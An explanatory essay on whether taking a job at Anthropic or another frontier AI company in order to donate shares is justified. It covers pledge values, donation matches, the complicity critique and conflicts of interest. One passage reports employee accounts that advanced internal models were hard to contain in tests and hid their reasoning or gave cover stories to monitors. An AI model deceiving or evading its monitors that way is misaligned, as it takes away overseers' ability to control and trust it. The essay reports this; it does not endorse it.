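A safety researcher at an AI company can do direct work and also donate large sums. By the earlier estimate, the average pledge by an Anthropic employee was worth about $8.7 million. A nonprofit researcher on $150,000 a year would need 58 years to earn that much. An engineer who makes the company's models more powerful may own just as many shares and support the same charities, but many people who worry about AI think her job increases the danger that her donations are meant to reduce.

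### Safety, capabilities and support jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) recommends a minority of the jobs at the companies with the most capable models. These include alignment research, some governance work, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, and writing the rules by which a company decides whether a model is safe to release. 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall.

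Capabilities jobs involve making AI models more powerful. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that people who train larger models speed up progress most, and that people who refine finished models speed it up less. That distinction is now much less accurate, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and usually comes after its initial training, has become one of the main sources of improvement.

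Support jobs include sales, design, human resources and operations. 80,000 Hours argues that such work mainly helps the company succeed and so speeds up AI, which means that accounting for Anthropic isn't neutral in the way that accounting for a supermarket might be. It advises readers to avoid both capabilities and support jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about its effect on the world. It makes some exceptions, such as running operations for a safety team.

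An applicant can't always tell from a job title whether the work will mainly make AI safer or more capable. Alignment researchers developed training on human feedback, which made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. An applicant should ask what she would work on and, if hired, check again after a year.

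### Joining in late 2026

Suppose an engineer joins Anthropic in December 2026. A year earlier, a reader of Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. If we guess that $300,000 of this is salary and $250,000 is shares, she would receive about 11,400 shares over four years, worth $1 million at the price on 23 November. Many support staff would earn less.

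According to an Anthropic employee in the same discussion, the one-to-one match for later employees covers up to a quarter of their shares. If she qualifies and uses the full match, she would give $62,500 in shares each year and charities would receive $125,000, as much as Kaufman could give.

She owes income tax on the shares when she receives them, but she can deduct the gift. At a federal rate of 35 percent and a state rate of 10 percent, the gift costs her about $35,300 after tax. The donor earning $250,000 in the earlier example paid almost the same for a gift of $50,000.

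The number of shares is fixed when she joins, so the value of her gift depends on the price when she receives them:

| Share price | Her shares, per year | Charities receive, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $114,000 | $57,000 |
| $87.64 (23 November 2026) | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| $120 | $342,000 | $171,000 |
| $351 (about four times as high) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

Her gift in the last row would do less good than its size suggests, because if Anthropic's shares quadruple, its other donors will be four times as rich too. If the field's money also quadrupled while the number of suitable people stayed the same, each extra dollar would do half as much good, according to the formula used earlier with *a* at 0.5. Her $500,000 would then do only as much good as $250,000 does now. In the first row the opposite happens, so each dollar of her smaller gift would do more good.

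She could give more than the company matches. If she gives away half of her total pay, as Kaufman did, she donates $275,000, and the match brings this to $337,500. A trader with the same pay who also gives away half donates $275,000. If the share price holds steady, the AI company's advantage over an equally well-paid job elsewhere is therefore the $62,500 annual match. Someone who can get that kind of job in another industry gives up fairly little by staying out of AI.

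### The employee of 2021

Most of the large pledges come from people who joined much earlier. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* traces the company's value from $4 billion to $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. At the price on 23 November it was worth almost $1.6 trillion.

An employee might have received $100,000 in Anthropic shares when the company was worth $4 billion. The company's value has since risen about 400-fold, but it has also issued many new shares, which diluted hers. If dilution halved her percentage stake, her shares are now worth about $20 million. Early employees can have half their shares matched three to one, so she could pledge $10 million and charities would receive $40 million. Someone who joined in 2021, when the company was just starting, may have done even better.

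For the newcomer's shares to grow as much, Anthropic would have to be worth about $320 trillion, more than all the world's listed companies combined. The early employee also joined a small startup whose shares could have ended up worthless. Stories about employees' pledges leave out people who took the same risk at startups that failed, because they had no valuable shares to pledge.

The newcomer's shares may still do well. In early 2026 Transformer reported that many of Anthropic's staff seemed to think investors undervalued the company, and that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell. But the price now reflects the growth investors expect, and anyone who expects more can buy shares on the stock market without working for Anthropic.

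### Why Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and values its model Claude should have. He thought the work was important and that he was unusually well suited to it. He had also been writing about AI development from a distance and wanted to see which of his ideas about alignment would work in practice.

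Other people give more general reasons to do safety research inside a company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* emphasises able colleagues, mentors, and skills useful in later jobs. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers there can study stronger models and use more computing power, but warns against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture.

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that neither his new employer, Anthropic, nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. But he expects others to try regardless, and he feels worse about the current race when he imagines it without Anthropic. A leading company can show its rivals good safety practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he is wary of counting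 on it to do any of this when doing so would seriously hurt its business.

Carlsmith also thinks people can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall, so his decision doesn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He was more troubled by the objection that Anthropic already employs a large part of the AI safety community, and that the field might do better if those people were spread among governments, nonprofits and other companies. He accepts that he is adding to this concentration by working there.

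His reasons are mostly about one unusual job and wouldn't apply to an engineer who makes Claude faster. He doesn't present donations as his reason for going, though in reply to a reader he named them as one reason to accept the shares, along with security, freedom in his later career and perhaps raising children. His essay makes a good case for some direct work at AI companies but gives little support to earning to give at one.

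### The charge of complicity

Critics object that employees are helping to build the technology they fear. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers "No" to every engineer who asks whether to work at a leading AI company. It argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe, however much it cares about alignment.

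Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is less certain. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether people may build a technology that threatens everyone because they would build it more safely than their competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. By that standard, an employee who donates to campaigns for an international halt has a better defence than one who donates the same amount to research her employer would have done anyway.

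On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They call it "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of dropping its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

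The signatories include safety researchers, Nobel laureates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and so presumably doesn't object to the speed. According to the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, they all fear companies that mistake their own dominance for the greater good. The text accuses both Anthropic and its rivals of racing, so it gives an applicant little help in choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. It is more relevant to somebody deciding between Anthropic and a bank who has heard that Anthropic is the safe AI company.

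Some employees share the critics' fears. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios, who said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff had found these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave cover stories to the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree.

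OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Earlier, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson claimed it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The training delay is the best evidence in these replies because the company had to give something up.

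These fears give an engineer who mainly wants the money a reason to earn it elsewhere, but they can be a reason for a safety researcher to apply, since some of the hardest problems are inside the companies.

### Can donations make up for the harm?

80,000 Hours' rule against taking a harmful job in order to donate allows almost no exceptions. Under this rule, the newcomer can't count her $125,000 in favour of a capabilities job she believes to be harmful. She has to judge the job as if she would donate nothing, and treat the donations as a bonus if she still thinks the job is acceptable.

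Even without the rule, the donations may not be large enough to offset the harm. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021. If a new researcher makes the whole field 1/6,000 faster for a year, dangerous systems would arrive about an hour and a half sooner. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, so an hour and a half of its spending comes to $167,000. By this measure, the researcher's work costs AI safety more than the $125,000 that reaches charities through her.

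That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A strong engineer at a leading company probably speeds up progress more than a typical conference author, but far more people now work on AI, and models do a growing part of the research. An hour of preparation may also be worth much more or much less than it costs. But a donor who can't tell whether her job does more harm than her gifts do good has a strong reason to choose a different job.

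80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse MacAskill had made for his petrochemical engineer, that someone else would do the work anyway. The high salaries suggest that AI companies are short of people, so one more employee probably does add to the work that gets done.

Its overall verdict on AI company jobs is "it's complicated". It thinks such a job may be the best option for some of its readers, but that other jobs at the same companies may be extremely harmful. It last substantially revised this advice in August 2024, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitments and long before the listing, so its comparisons between companies are out of date. It also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too.

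### Where the two sides disagree

Most people in this debate agree that AI could be catastrophic, and many of them want governments to restrain it. They disagree about what difference one more employee or one more careful company would make.

One dispute is whether Anthropic makes its rivals safer or only speeds them up. In 2023 it published a policy on which safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign of influence. But that influence can also weaken safeguards, since competitors now have less reason to keep promises that Anthropic has dropped. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and as Carlsmith notes, anyone trying to work it out has to guess what its staff would have done instead.

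People also disagree about how useful extra time is. If safety researchers mostly need to study the most powerful models, they learn less in a year without them. 80,000 Hours adds that a delay now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because computing power would keep accumulating during the delay. But if the world needs the time to negotiate a halt, every extra month is valuable. An engineer who believes this should avoid even a support job that makes the company more successful.

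The last disagreement is about whether Anthropic will give up a lot of money when safety requires it. Delaying a training run is only a small test of this. Employees have seen more of the company than outsiders have, but some fear their executives will choose profits, while others who have seen just as much trust them. Employees have also mostly chosen to join and stay, so even a survey of all of them would probably be biased in the company's favor.

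### What the shares do to judgement

One reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable owning shares in a company whose model he would help evaluate. If he found that further training was unsafe, saying so could cost him a lot of money. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now and to give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

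An Anthropic employee who had made a binding pledge of half their shares was less worried, because colleagues had pledged far more and would support similar causes. Even without their own pledge, the employee would have had 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed.

This may be true, but it makes the conflict harder to escape. If a pause in training cut the share price by a tenth, the newcomer would lose about $100,000 on her four-year grant, while the roughly 3 billion shares committed to charities would lose some $26 billion. Even a person who cares nothing for money can hesitate to argue for a pause that seems to take $26 billion from the causes she believes in. Giving up her own shares wouldn't remove that temptation, and people at nonprofits that hope for the donations face it too.

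The employee said they never seemed to think about their shares when arguing for things that would cost Anthropic money. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distort judgement more than shares do. That seems plausible but hardly reassuring, since a new employee would have all of these influences as well as the shares.

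Some remedies are simple. Once the lockup ends, donors can sell pledged shares and invest the money in something that doesn't depend on AI, so that a pause would no longer cost the charities much. Companies could also pay safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith considered this but noted that if it lowered their total pay, researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities jobs instead.

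Leaving is also expensive. If the newcomer resigns after two years, she gives up $500,000 in shares, assuming the share price stays steady. 80,000 Hours advises people in her position to keep savings, friends and sources of ideas outside the company, so that they can quit if the work turns out to be harmful. The exit terms are also worth reading, because OpenAI used to put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. It stopped after a public outcry in May 2024. Carlsmith writes that Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind but no longer enforces them.

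### Who will criticise the donors' employer?

Nonprofits that test AI models, or argue for laws to restrain them, may soon depend on money from employees of the companies they watch. Anthropic's revised safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

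Nonprofits' rules on donations from AI companies and their staff differ widely. METR's ban extends to people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it says it has generally been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't take personal donations from the staff of leading AI companies. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies themselves. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from these companies' employees.

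Donors who work at an AI company can weaken its critics without threatening anyone, simply by not funding them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But a large grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't always stop the recipient from criticising Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving signed the November statement against the company after his research group, Resolution, had received its $160 million. Signing would take more courage for the head of a small charity whose grant was about to run out.

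There is little public record of what employees have funded. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener. If it all went directly to the candidates, as few as 15 people could have given it within the legal limits. The sum is less than a thousandth of what the donation match cost Anthropic in 2025. The gifts show that some employees will pay to elect politicians who want to regulate AI, but they are weak evidence that employees give independently of the company, because Anthropic was funding a group that backed two of the four.

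Much less is known about gifts to charities. In late 2025 the employee with the binding pledge wrote that colleagues had arranged some very large donations, most of them still confidential. Many who had been able to sell shares early had used the money to buy more shares, expecting to give more later. The employee had also begun to wonder whether pledging so much to 501(c)(3) charities was a mistake, since political gifts might do more good.

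Once the lockup ends in 2027, the money should be easier to trace, though donor-advised funds don't have to name the person behind each grant. Groups such as PauseAI and MIRI could help by publishing how much they receive from AI company employees, even if the amount is zero.
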